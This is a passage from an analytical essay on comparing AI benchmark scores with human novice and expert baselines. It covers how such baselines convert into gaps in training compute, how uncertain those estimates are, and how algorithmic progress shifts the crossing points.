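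| Human mark | AI reached it by | Months after GPT-4 | Effective compute since GPT-4 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medallist's 90% on MATH | December 2024 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | 28 | 2.7 |
| Perfect Olympiad score | July 2026 | 40 | 3.9 |

These estimates are crude because they assume a steady growth rate and Redwood Research's figure is uncertain. Systems at this level also reason for a long time on each problem, which raises scores without extra training. Still, a gap of about 2 to 3 effective OOMs between a student who dislikes mathematics and an Olympiad gold medallist is small for such a large difference in skill.

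### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of about 300 problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that Fields Medalists find difficult. When FrontierMath came out in 2024, models solved under 2% of the problems.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a human baseline from a contest at MIT. About 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. Between them, the teams solved eight questions, about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium reasoning setting, beat the average team but did not match the eight teams combined.

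The 35% expert baseline is unusual because it counts a question as solved if any team solved it. No single team did that well, so a fair comparison would let a model try each question several times. But the teams had only 4.5 hours for problems that can take a specialist days, so experts working at their own pace would probably solve far more than 35%.

AI has since improved well beyond its level in that contest. Garre and colleagues cite a score of 48% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, for Google's AI co-mathematician, an agentic system. The MIT teams answered a different selection of questions, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But a system that solves nearly half of the hardest tier would very likely have beaten the combined teams on their 23 questions. Garre and colleagues don't give the system's training compute, and OpenAI never published the compute for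 the model in the contest.

### Research problems

Riemann-Bench is a set of 25 research-level problems meant to be ones that models still couldn't solve. The mathematicians who wrote them often needed weeks to solve their own, and two other experts solved each one from scratch to check the answer. Of the seven models that Garre and colleagues tested, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 6%.

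That result already understates what AI can do. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Such problems have no human percentage score to plot on a scaling curve, because only the few people who spent weeks or years on a particular problem have solved it.

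## Who counted as a novice and who as an expert

The people who set the human scores ranged from anonymous crowd workers to an Olympiad medallist and worked under very different conditions. Dashes mark details missing from the usual accounts of a baseline.

| Baseline | Who they were | Number | Pay | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU novice, 34.5% | Crowd workers without special training | – | – | – | – |
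| MMLU expert, 89.8% | Nobody (estimate from 95th-percentile exam candidates) | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPQA non-experts, 34% | People with or studying for PhDs in other fields | 3 per question | Almost $100 an hour on average | Over 35 minutes per question | Web search |
| GPQA specialists, 65% | People with or studying for PhDs in the question's field | 2 per question | Almost $100 an hour on average | About 15 minutes per question | – |
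| GPQA Diamond, 69.7% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | – | – | – | – |
| LSAT, GRE and bar exam percentiles | Everyone who sat the exam | Thousands | None | Exam's own limit | Exam's own rules |
| MATH novice, 40% | Computer science PhD student who dislikes mathematics | 1 | – | 3 minutes per problem | None |
| MATH expert, 90% | University student with three Olympiad golds | 1 | – | 3 minutes per problem | None |
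| AIME average, 29–42% | School students who did well in an earlier contest | Thousands | None | 12 minutes per question | No calculator |
| FrontierMath, 35% | Strong undergraduates and subject experts | About 40, in 8 teams | – | 4.5 hours for 23 questions | Internet |

MMLU compares untrained people with candidates near the top of each exam, which widens the gap in training compute between matching a novice and matching an expert. The gap is narrower on GPQA and MATH because their novices were highly educated, which raised the novice baseline, and their experts were short of time, which lowered the expert baseline.

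Differences in pay can also create a gap between novices and experts that has nothing to do with knowledge. In *Neo-Classic* (2026), a test on classical Chinese poetry, the generalists were university graduates who answered for fun and without reward, while the specialists received more than the local minimum wage for 80 questions each. Some of the difference in their scores may therefore come from effort. GPQA avoided this by paying both groups well. Workers behind the "human performance" figures on older language tests were paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

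A newer problem is that participants can ask a model for help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers through the survey site Prolific at £15 an hour and let them use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. That suits a study of people working with AI, but a baseline collected this way will rise whenever the tools improve, so it can't serve as a fixed reference point on a scaling curve. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, banned AI help and checked for it by reviewing screenshots of participants' work and comparing their submissions with model-written answers. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about which experiments to run, handles the problem more neatly by giving people and models the same AI coding assistant and computing budget. The people may not use AI to design experiments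 or interpret the results.

### Labels that move

Whether a doctoral student counts as an expert depends on the study and how close the questions are to their own field. GPQA classes doctoral students as non-experts on questions outside their field, though its non-experts would count as experts on most other tests. In *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), a study of predicting how well models handle different languages, the novices are undergraduates in computer science or AI, and the four experts include a PhD student and two researchers with one to three years of experience.

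In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to bring order to this by sorting published baselines into four tiers:

- Average Human: crowd workers and other non-specialists.
- Skilled Generalist: people with advanced education in another field.
- Domain Expert: PhD-level specialists and expert professionals.
- Top Performer: elite performers, such as the top 5% of test-takers.

Under this scheme, MMLU's crowd workers are Average Humans, while GPQA's non-experts and the PhD student who took MATH are Skilled Generalists. The novice baseline therefore comes from a different tier on MMLU than on the other two tests.

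The group labelled the 89.8% on MMLU a Domain Expert score and the Olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH a Top Performer score. By September, it had moved the MMLU score to a new tier, High School Top Performer, and the MATH score to Domain Expert, although nobody had retaken either test and the scores were the same.

| Scores | Compute width | Label in March 2026 | Label in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
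| MMLU, 34.5% to 89.8% | At least 2.4 OOMs | Average Human to Domain Expert | Average Human to High School Top Performer |
| MATH, 40% to 90% | 2.9 OOMs | Skilled Generalist to Top Performer | Skilled Generalist to Domain Expert |

The new labels leave the widths in OOMs unchanged, but they change the answer to how much compute separates a generalist from an expert. Under the March labels, a reader would have looked for a MATH expert somewhere below the medallist. If the reader had picked the student who likes mathematics and scored 75%, the width would be (75 − 40) / 17 = 2.1 OOMs. Under the September labels, the width is 2.9 OOMs.

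On MMLU, the change leaves no expert score. If 89.8% is only what a very good school pupil would get, a real specialist should score higher, and the compute gap between novice and specialist is larger than the published scores can show. Suppose the specialist would get 93%, a little below the test's practical ceiling. At 5 points per OOM, the slope between Meta's two larger Llama 3.1 models, the extra 3.2 points add 0.6 OOMs. This raises the estimate based on the same slope from 3.1 to 3.7 OOMs.

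Neither label really fits the MMLU figure. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from 95th-percentile scores, which would make it a Top Performer score under the group's own March definition, and "High School" doesn't suit the medical licensing questions. The medallist is also hard to place, because he or she is a university student with no PhD but is almost certainly better at contest problems than most people with one.

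### Experts outside their speciality

People with a PhD in the tested field aren't guaranteed a high score. RAND, an American research institute, compiled results for these PhD holders on a range of biology and chemistry tests.

| Test | What it covers | In-field PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, protocol questions | Errors in laboratory protocols | 79% |
| LAB-Bench, sequence questions | DNA and protein sequences | 78% |
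| GPQA, chemistry | Graduate-level problems | 72% |
| LAB-Bench, literature questions | Findings in research papers | 70% |
| GPQA, biology | Graduate-level problems | 66.7% |
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge | 60.5% |
| LAB-Bench, cloning questions | Planning molecular cloning | 60% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Hazardous knowledge | 43.3% |

The chemists' 43.3% is the most surprising score. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has four options per question, so after correcting for guessing, the chemists knew about 24% of the answers and the biologists about 47%. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes many WMDP questions as resembling a science quiz. That would explain the low scores, because a chemist who knows one area deeply has little reason to remember facts from the others. A language model has read about all of them, which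 gives it a large advantage on such a test.

A low expert score narrows the compute width. At the toy slope of 15 points per OOM, going from chance to the biologists' score would take 2.4 OOMs, but reaching the chemists' score would take only 1.2. Both groups have the same credential, so the difference comes from how well each test matches what its experts know.

Novices' scores on GPQA's main question set vary by subject. PhDs from other fields scored 43% on the biology questions and 31% on the chemistry questions, which is 24 and 41 points below the in-field PhDs. At the 12 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute that Epoch AI found on the harder Diamond subset, those gaps correspond to 2.0 and 3.4 OOMs. Biology answers may be easier for an outsider to find with a search engine.

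Even within a subject, scores depend on how closely the questions match the person's work. Eight chemists answered the same 600 questions for *ChemExplain* (2026), and one of them got 94.1% right within his own domain. No chemist scored above 80.0% on the whole set, so he did at least 14 points better in his domain than overall. On a curve that rises 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, that gap between two reasonable meanings of "expert" equals more than one order of magnitude.

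Some researchers therefore match people to questions before testing them. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments, assigned each participant to subfields they knew. Participants answered the questions first without background material and then with it, as the models had. About three quarters of them had doctorates and 7.7% had only a bachelor's degree. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave biologists only the questions from its molecular biology test that fitted their expertise, and their median score was still below 33%. Virologists who took another of its tests averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, with internet access.

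Current models are far above these scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the model it introduces, scored 48.5% on the molecular biology test. On World-Class Biology, where PhD-level biologists averaged under 14%, Beam scored 37.9%, eighth among 13 models, and Kimi K3 led with 47.9%. Such tests are useful for tracking models but nearly useless for measuring how much compute separates novices from experts. Novices can't score below zero on free-form questions, so the gap between novice and expert scores is at most 14 points, or less than 1 OOM at 15 points per OOM.

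### One person, an average or a committee

The 2026 studies differ in how they combine several experts' answers into one number. *ABC-Bench* uses the mean. SecureBio uses the median on the molecular biology test and the mean on World-Class Biology. *TasteVal* probably has the most demanding human baseline of the year. It uses the best human attempt at each task, and at least two people try each one. Its 24 participants had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the researchers paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

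Using the best score instead of the average raises the human baseline by an amount that depends on how many people took part. If ability follows a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people is on average 0.56 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 SDs above it. Ryan Greenblatt derived a rate of roughly 1 SD per OOM from exam results. At that rate, using the best of eight would raise the expert crossing point by about 1.4 OOMs. The eight chemists in *ChemExplain* had a narrow spread of scores (68.3% for the worst, 73.3% on average and 80.0% for the best), so using the best score there raises the baseline by less than 7 points.

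MATH is an extreme case because its usual novice and expert baselines are the lowest and highest scores in a group of six students. Even if all six came from one population, with no novices or experts among them, the best and worst scores would on average be 2.5 standard deviations apart. The order of the scores does match what Hendrycks and colleagues knew about each student's interest in mathematics and contest record, so the gap isn't an accident. But the average scores of students who dislike mathematics and of medallists would be easier to interpret than the scores of two individuals.

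Committees score higher still. Suppose that three GPQA specialists, each with a 65% chance of being right, answered independently and the majority decided. The chance that at least two of them are right is

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 72%

A committee of five specialists would score 76%. At 12 points per OOM, a model would need about 1 OOM more training compute to match the committee than to match a single specialist. Real committees would gain less if their members share the same misconceptions, or more if they could discuss the problem. The gap between individuals and panels can be large in practice. On the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the Policy Lab lists 77% for average crowd workers and 98% for a panel. The panel got credit for a puzzle when at least two people solved it.

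Some older "human performance" figures are group scores, though this isn't obvious. For several tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the figure is the score of a majority vote among five crowd workers on 100 questions. Only workers who had scored at or above the median in training could take part. Comparing a model's single answers with that figure makes the model look worse than comparing them with a typical worker's answers would.

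Which version to use depends on what the forecast is for. An employer wondering whether a model can do one specialist's job should look at the typical individual. A laboratory whose teams already check each other's work would learn more from a committee, and the Policy Lab points out that individual experts are not the limit of what people can do. A compute width should use the same kind of number at both ends. Comparing a crowd worker's average with the best of eight specialists mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of picking a winner. The same applies to models, since a majority vote over many attempts is also a committee.

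### What a sound baseline would need

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most claims of "super-human" AI rest on human baselines that can't support them. They drew on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, condensed its recommendations into a checklist, and used it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and models reliably. The dashes in the table above are examples of poor documentation. MMLU's main text has one sentence about the crowd workers, which gives their score and where they came from.

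*Position* is about evaluations in general. A narrower standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), spells out what a developer should disclose:

- how many people took part, what qualified them and how the developer recruited them;
- the testing conditions, including what resources people could use;
- any differences between the human test and the AI test;
- a reason for the choice of summary figure, if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

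Disclosure would not fix the sample itself. Nguyen and colleagues object to both MATH's six students and MMLU's crowd workers because they were convenience samples. Designers of large school surveys instead start by deciding which population they want to describe. They then try out the questions on a sample meant to represent it, drop those that fail to separate strong pupils from weak ones, and only then set the scale. Nguyen and colleagues used questions from one such survey, the 2011 round of TIMSS, to compare GPT-4 and Gemini with eighth-grade pupils in 56 populations, and their results differed from those of ordinary benchmark scoring.

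*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for adults. Its human baseline would come from a large, demographically representative sample of people with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That would define the novice, but on hard tests the width would have no starting point. If PhDs with a search engine scored 34% on GPQA, a representative sample of adults would probably be guessing, and a score at chance has no crossing point, so the method only works if the novice knows something about the subject.

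Defenders of crude baselines reasonably reply that a rough human mark is more informative than none. A model's score on a combined capability scale means little without a human score to compare it with. One commenter objected that models can't have passed average people and experts, because those people are still employable. The Policy Lab agreed that a benchmark score doesn't show that a model can replace anyone, but answered that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than the leading models. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise called their six-student comparison on MATH "rough but informative".

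The reply is convincing on whether models have passed a given group of people. On GPQA they have beaten every human score by so much that a better sample of specialists would be unlikely to reverse the result. The width is more sensitive to errors in the human scores, because it is a difference between two of them and most estimates are only 2 to 5 OOMs. At slopes of 12 to 17 points per OOM, a ten-point error at one end changes the width by about 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs. That is acceptable for forecasting, provided the width comes with a description of the people at each end. For example, "from a crowd worker to a 95th-percentile exam candidate" would have meant the same thing in March 2026 as in September.

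## Putting error bars on the crossing points

Error in a compute width has five sources: the human baselines, the models' scores, the slope of the scaling curve, the estimates of training compute and the assumed shape of the curve. Most published baselines and scores lack error bars, but readers can estimate them roughly from the number of questions and the number of people tested.

### Converting points into orders of magnitude

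On a straight scaling curve, a model's score is a + b × x, where x is the logarithm of its training compute and b is the slope in points per order of magnitude (OOM). Setting the score equal to a human baseline h and solving for x gives the crossing point:

x = (h − a) / b

If the baseline is wrong by s points, the crossing becomes (h + s − a) / b, so it moves by

s / b OOMs

A four-point error moves the crossing point by 0.24 OOMs if scores rise 17 points per OOM, and by 0.33 OOMs if they rise 12. If they rise only 5, as they do between Meta's two larger Llama 3.1 models on MMLU, the same error moves it by 0.8 OOMs.

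A width needs two crossings, and researchers often read each one off a model that scored close to the baseline. Let X_E and X_N be the logarithms of the compute of the models nearest the expert and novice baselines, and m_E and m_N their scores. Each crossing is the model's compute plus a correction for the remaining gap in score, so the width is

W = X_E − X_N + G / b, where G = (h_E − m_E) − (h_N − m_N)

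When the errors are small, the variance of W is approximately

Var(W) ≈ Var(X_E − X_N) + Var(G) / b² + (G / b)² × Var(b) / b² + V_shape

- Var(X_E − X_N) is the error in the compute estimates. It equals the sum of their two variances minus twice their covariance, so an error that both estimates share cancels out.
- Var(G) is the error in the scores. For independent scores, it is the sum of the variances of h_E, h_N, m_E and m_N. If people and models answered the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all four scores, and much of that error cancels too.
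- Var(b) is the error in the slope. It matters more the further the baselines lie from the models' scores.
- V_shape allows for curves of a different shape that fit the data about as well.

The formula leaves out covariances between the slope and the other quantities. If one straight line supplies both crossings, G / b is simply W, and the formula shortens to

Var(W) ≈ [σ²(h_E) + σ²(h_N) + W² × σ²(b)] / b²

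where σ is the standard error of each quantity. The errors in the models' scores and compute are still there, but they now act through the slope, because noisy points make it less certain.

### Errors in the scores

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

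√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. On the 5,000 problems of the full MATH test, the standard error at the same score is 0.7 points.

Some of this error comes from the choice of questions and some from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. Having the model answer every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and having it answer four times cuts it by half, but repetition doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of questions.

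Epoch AI lists a standard deviation beside each GPQA Diamond score, mostly between 2 and 4 points. It does not define the figure, which probably measures variation between repeated runs. For Llama 2-70B, which scored 25%, it lists 0.6 points, whereas Miller's formula gives 3.1.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Human baselines have the same problem if a few people each answer many questions, because one person's answers are correlated.

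### MATH: twenty problems and two students

The MATH baselines come from one student who solved 8 of 20 problems and another who solved 18. The standard errors are 11.0 points for the novice and 6.7 for the expert. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, runs from 77% to 103% for the expert, but no score can exceed 100%. An exact binomial interval stays within that limit. For the novice, its lower end is the success rate that gives a 2.5% chance of solving 8 or more problems, and its upper end is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of solving 8 or fewer.

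| Student | Score | 95% interval | Width of interval | At 14 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 8/20 (40%) | 19% to 64% | 45 points | 3.2 OOMs |
| Expert | 18/20 (90%) | 68% to 99% | 30 points | 2.2 OOMs |

The slope of 14 is the average of the four estimates for MATH given earlier (17, 13, 16 and 9 points per OOM). At that slope, the range for the novice crossing spans about 3.2 OOMs of compute, a factor of about 1,600. The estimated width between the novice and expert crossings is only 50 / 14 = 3.6 OOMs.

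If the two students' errors are independent, the standard error of the 50-point gap is √(11.0² + 6.7²), or 12.8 points. But they worked on the same 20 problems, and Miller recommends comparing such scores question by question. Hendrycks and colleagues report only total scores. The standard error of the gap is about 11 points if the medallist solved every problem the novice solved, and 15 points if both of the medallist's mistakes were on problems the novice got right.

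The slope adds about as much uncertainty as the students do. The four estimates have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, which is a crude stand-in for the slope's standard error because they come from overlapping sets of models. The short formula then gives

Var(W) ≈ (12.8² + 3.6² × 3.6²) / 14² ≈ 1.7

where one 3.6 is the width in OOMs and the other is the slope's error in points. The standard error of W is 1.3 OOMs, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 6.1.

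### What one person's score leaves out

The interval of 19% to 64% describes how this particular student would do on other problems from MATH. It says nothing about how other students who dislike mathematics would do. If J people answer the same n questions, the variance of their average score is roughly

σ²(people) / J + σ²(questions) / n + σ²(rest) / (J × n)

where "rest" covers luck and the fact that different people find different questions hard. Adding questions shrinks the last two terms but leaves the variation between people untouched. Nor can the data show how large that variation is when J is 1, because estimating a spread means comparing at least two people.

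Eight chemists each answered 600 questions for *ChemExplain*, and their scores ran from 68.3% to 80.0%. That range is typical for eight people if the standard deviation between them is about 4 points. The binomial formula gives one chemist's score a standard error of only 1.8 points. A researcher who tested a single chemist and reported that error bar would have missed most of the uncertainty about chemists, even though these eight had similar backgrounds.

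Students who dislike mathematics probably differ from one another more than chemists do. If their scores on MATH have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of a baseline from one such student is √(11² + 15²), or 19 points, which is 1.3 OOMs at 14 points per OOM. Testing the student on 100 problems instead of 20 would lower it only to 16 points. Testing ten students on the original 20 problems would lower it to 12 points or less. Studies that place many people and tests on a single scale can instead compute Bayesian intervals for whole groups.

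MMLU's expert score of 89.8% has no sampling error because it is an estimate, and nobody sat the test. A range of scores that seem defensible can take the place of a standard error. Allowing for wrong answer keys could lower the score to about 85.5%, and defining an expert as a true specialist rather than a good exam candidate could raise it to 93%. At 5 points per OOM, this 7.5-point range spans 1.5 OOMs of training compute. The range has no confidence level, and testing models on more questions would not narrow it.

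### GPQA Diamond: the choice of experts and the slope

On GPQA Diamond, a model's score typically has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, which is 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs of training compute at 12 points per OOM. The PhDs OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%, with a standard error of 3.3 points if each question got one answer, or 0.3 OOMs. Together, these give the crossing point a standard error of at most 0.4 OOMs.

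Replacing those PhDs with the specialists who validated the questions raises the expert score by 11.5 points, which moves the crossing by about one order of magnitude. Running the models more often would therefore do little to improve the estimate. Reporting two error-bar widths, each labelled with its expert group, is more informative than averaging over the groups. Averaging would treat the choice of group as random error, but the selection of the questions inflated the validators' score.

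The slope is less certain than either score. Epoch AI's table has 20 models with both a GPQA Diamond score and a compute estimate. An ordinary least-squares line through them, which Epoch AI did not publish, rises by 10.8 points per OOM. This slope is close to Epoch AI's figure of 12, but it has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 4 to 18. The models typically lie about 8 points above or below the line, which is equivalent to 0.8 OOMs of compute.

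The PhDs scored 44.7 points above chance, a width of 4.1 OOMs on this line. The short formula gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 OOMs, but it wrongly assumes that the error in a ratio is symmetric. If the true slope is 5 points per OOM below the estimate, the width nearly doubles to 7.7 OOMs, but if it is 5 points above, the width falls only to 2.8.

### Fieller intervals and flat slopes

A Fieller interval, named after the British statistician Edgar Fieller, handles the ratio directly. Let D be the gap between the two human scores. If W is the true width, then D − W × b should be zero apart from random error, and the variance of that error is σ²(D) + W² × σ²(b). The interval contains every W that passes the test

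(D − W × b)² ≤ t² × [σ²(D) + W² × σ²(b)]

Here t is about 2.1 for a line through 20 models and 1.96 for a large sample. Solving the quadratic for W gives the two ends of the interval. The interval runs from 2.5 to 11 OOMs in the GPQA Diamond example and from 1.6 to 8.0 OOMs in the MATH example, where the simpler formula gives 1.0 to 6.1.

The method also shows when the data cannot support an upper limit. Epoch AI says that scores rise by 12 points per OOM above 10^24 FLOP, but a line through the 14 models in its table with at least that much compute rises by only 3.9, with a standard error of 3.3. Epoch AI may have used a larger set, since its commentary mentions models such as DeepSeek-R1 that the table omits. With the 14 models alone, the slope could be zero, so more compute might never take a model to the expert line. The simple formula gives a width of 11.5 OOMs, plus or minus 21. The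 Fieller test accepts every width above about 4 OOMs, and also some large negative widths that make no sense.

None of these intervals accounts for improvements in methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the PhDs' score on GPQA with 1.6 OOMs more compute than Llama 2-70B, which scored at chance. That gap is below the lower end of the GPQA interval because the interval covers only random error around a fixed line, and better methods shifted the line.

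### Floors, ceilings and the wrong curve

Dividing by the slope also fails where the curve bends. On the sigmoid from the earlier toy example, which climbs from 25% to 100% and gains 15 points per OOM at its steepest, the slope at a score p is

0.8 × (p − 25) × (100 − p) / 75

| Human baseline | Slope there (points per OOM) | Crossing if the true score is 4 points lower | Crossing if it is 4 points higher |
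|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.6 | None | 1.4 OOMs later |
| 34.5% | 6.6 | 0.8 OOMs earlier | 0.5 OOMs later |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 0.3 OOMs earlier | 0.3 OOMs later |
| 80% | 11.7 | 0.3 OOMs earlier | 0.4 OOMs later |
| 95% | 3.7 | 0.8 OOMs earlier | 2.1 OOMs later |

The simple rule works well in the middle of the range. Near the ceiling, an error in one direction shifts the crossing much more than an equal error in the other. Near the floor, the crossing can disappear, as it does for the non-experts on GPQA Diamond.

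An interval also assumes that the researcher chose the right kind of curve. The forecast that a model would need 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH was based on four sizes of GPT-2, whose scores lay almost exactly on a straight line. A least-squares fit gives a slope of 1.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of only 0.16. Even the steepest slope in the 95% interval, 1.9 points, would put 40% above 10^26 parameters, but Llama 3.1-405B reached it with about 4 × 10^11. The error came from assuming a straight line, and no calculation based on those four scores could have revealed it.

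The best protection is to fit several curves and compare the results. On MMLU, with the novice at 34.5% and the smaller size for Curie, the straight line put the novice crossing 2.6 OOMs below GPT-4 and the sigmoid put it 2.2 below. Half the difference, 0.2 OOMs, is a reasonable value for the square root of V_shape. This works only when the data surround the crossing. When the curve extends far beyond the last model, two curves can match at every known score and still cross the expert line many OOMs apart.

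### Errors in the compute estimates

Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three classes, each with a range that it expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, their standard deviation is half the width of the range on that scale, divided by 1.645.

| Epoch AI's confidence class | 90% range | Standard deviation (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
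| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | 0.29 |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | 0.61 |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | 0.91 |

Epoch AI's sources differ on how uncertain GPT-4's training compute is. Its benchmark data give a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which spans 0.73 OOMs and implies a standard deviation of 0.22 OOMs. But the documentation of its model database uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports. GPT-4 is 2.0 to 2.7 OOMs above the novice crossing on MMLU (8 × 10^22 FLOP) under the benchmark interval, and 0.9 to 3.9 OOMs above it under the wider range for speculative estimates.

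Independent errors in the inputs partly offset each other. For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). Multiplying the two low values and the two high values gives totals that differ by a factor of 4.6. Combining the ranges as independent errors, by adding their squares on a logarithmic scale, gives about a threefold range. This excludes uncertainty about what fraction of the chips' peak speed the run achieved.

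Many of the strongest models have no compute estimate to put an error bar on. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table, 28 of the 48 models have no compute figure, including the five with the highest scores. Epoch's list of 33 models thought to exceed 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has only nine estimates rated high-precision and none for GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps are therefore worst near the expert crossing, where forecasters most need the data.

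Epoch AI estimates some models' unknown training compute from their test scores. It fits a sigmoid of score against compute for each test, reads off the compute that would produce the model's score, and takes the median across tests. On models whose compute was already known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. In five of the seven published checks, the estimate was too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

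A likely reason is that a developer that trains more efficiently gets a higher score from the same compute, and the curve converts the extra points into extra compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way for that reason. It also tells users in its documentation to leave such estimates out of any analysis of scores against compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from scores and would make the slope look more certain than it is.

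Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that public estimates of its models' training compute err in the same direction. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, commented on backslashN's post about the news and worked through what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that. He also pointed out that Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 FLOP applied to most of its 2026 models, so its largest ones may have used more.

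Adding more models does not reduce a bias of this kind, and the bias cancels out of the width only if it affects both crossings equally. If the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is three times too high, for example, its distance from Llama 2-70B, whose compute is well documented, is 1.1 OOMs rather than 1.6.

Random errors in compute also make the width look larger, because they spread the models out horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. The 20 models in the GPQA Diamond fit have a standard deviation of 0.6 OOMs in estimated compute. If that spread includes errors of 0.29 OOMs, typical of Epoch AI's best class, the true slope is about 14 points per OOM instead of 10.8, and the width from chance to the PhDs' score falls from 4.1 to 3.2 OOMs.

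The figures also mix different kinds of operations. Nesov's guess counted operations on 8-bit numbers, which are faster and less precise than the 16-bit ones many developers use, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the difference. Totals that include reinforcement learning are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that it improved the model far more per FLOP than pretraining would have. Most figures also cover only the final training run. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 on that measure, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total, including experiments, was probably higher.

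### A simulation

A simulation can combine all these errors without assuming that the curve is straight or that the intervals are symmetric. It can be done with a short program, or in a few hours with a spreadsheet.

1. List the developer, compute estimate and test score of each model. Leave out compute figures that someone inferred from test scores.
2. Draw developers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original list, and take all the models of each one drawn. Drawing whole developers respects the fact that models from the same company share methods.
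3. Fit a curve to the drawn models, using a straight line in half the rounds and a sigmoid in the other half.
4. Draw the human scores. For someone who got k of n questions right, draw from a beta distribution with parameters k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5. Add a random amount for differences between people, and state its assumed size. For an estimated baseline such as MMLU's expert, draw from the range of defensible scores.
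5. Find both crossing points and subtract. If the slope is zero or negative, or a baseline lies outside the curve's floor and ceiling, record "no crossing".
6. Repeat 10,000 times and report the median, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and the share of rounds without a crossing.

The random draws in step 2 already reflect independent errors in the models' scores and compute, because those errors are part of the scatter in the data. Adding more noise to every compute figure would count those errors twice and flatten the slope further. A suspected bias needs a separate adjustment. For example, dividing the figures for all Claude models by a single random factor in each round, say between 1 and 4, would allow for overestimates of Claude's compute.

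A simple case can test the program. With the slope fixed at 14 points per OOM, no differences between people, and scores of 8/20 and 18/20, the 95% interval for the width should run from about 1.5 to 5 OOMs. Rounds without a crossing have to stay in the count, because dropping them would remove the cases in which the expert line is furthest away and make the interval too narrow.

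## Better methods, prompting and fine-tuning that move the crossing point

Error bars describe the uncertainty about one scaling curve, but developers keep changing the curve. When they improve the training method, clean up their data or teach a model to use a calculator, the model reaches the same score with less training compute, so its crossing points move left.

Some of these improvements make training more efficient. Researchers call the resulting fall in required compute algorithmic progress and report it as a yearly rate. Other improvements, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning, come after pretraining. Researchers express each of these as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount.

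### Rates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate is that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the research behind this estimate. Halving every 8 months reduces the required compute by a factor of 2.8 each year, and the ends of the interval correspond to yearly factors of 64 and 1.5.

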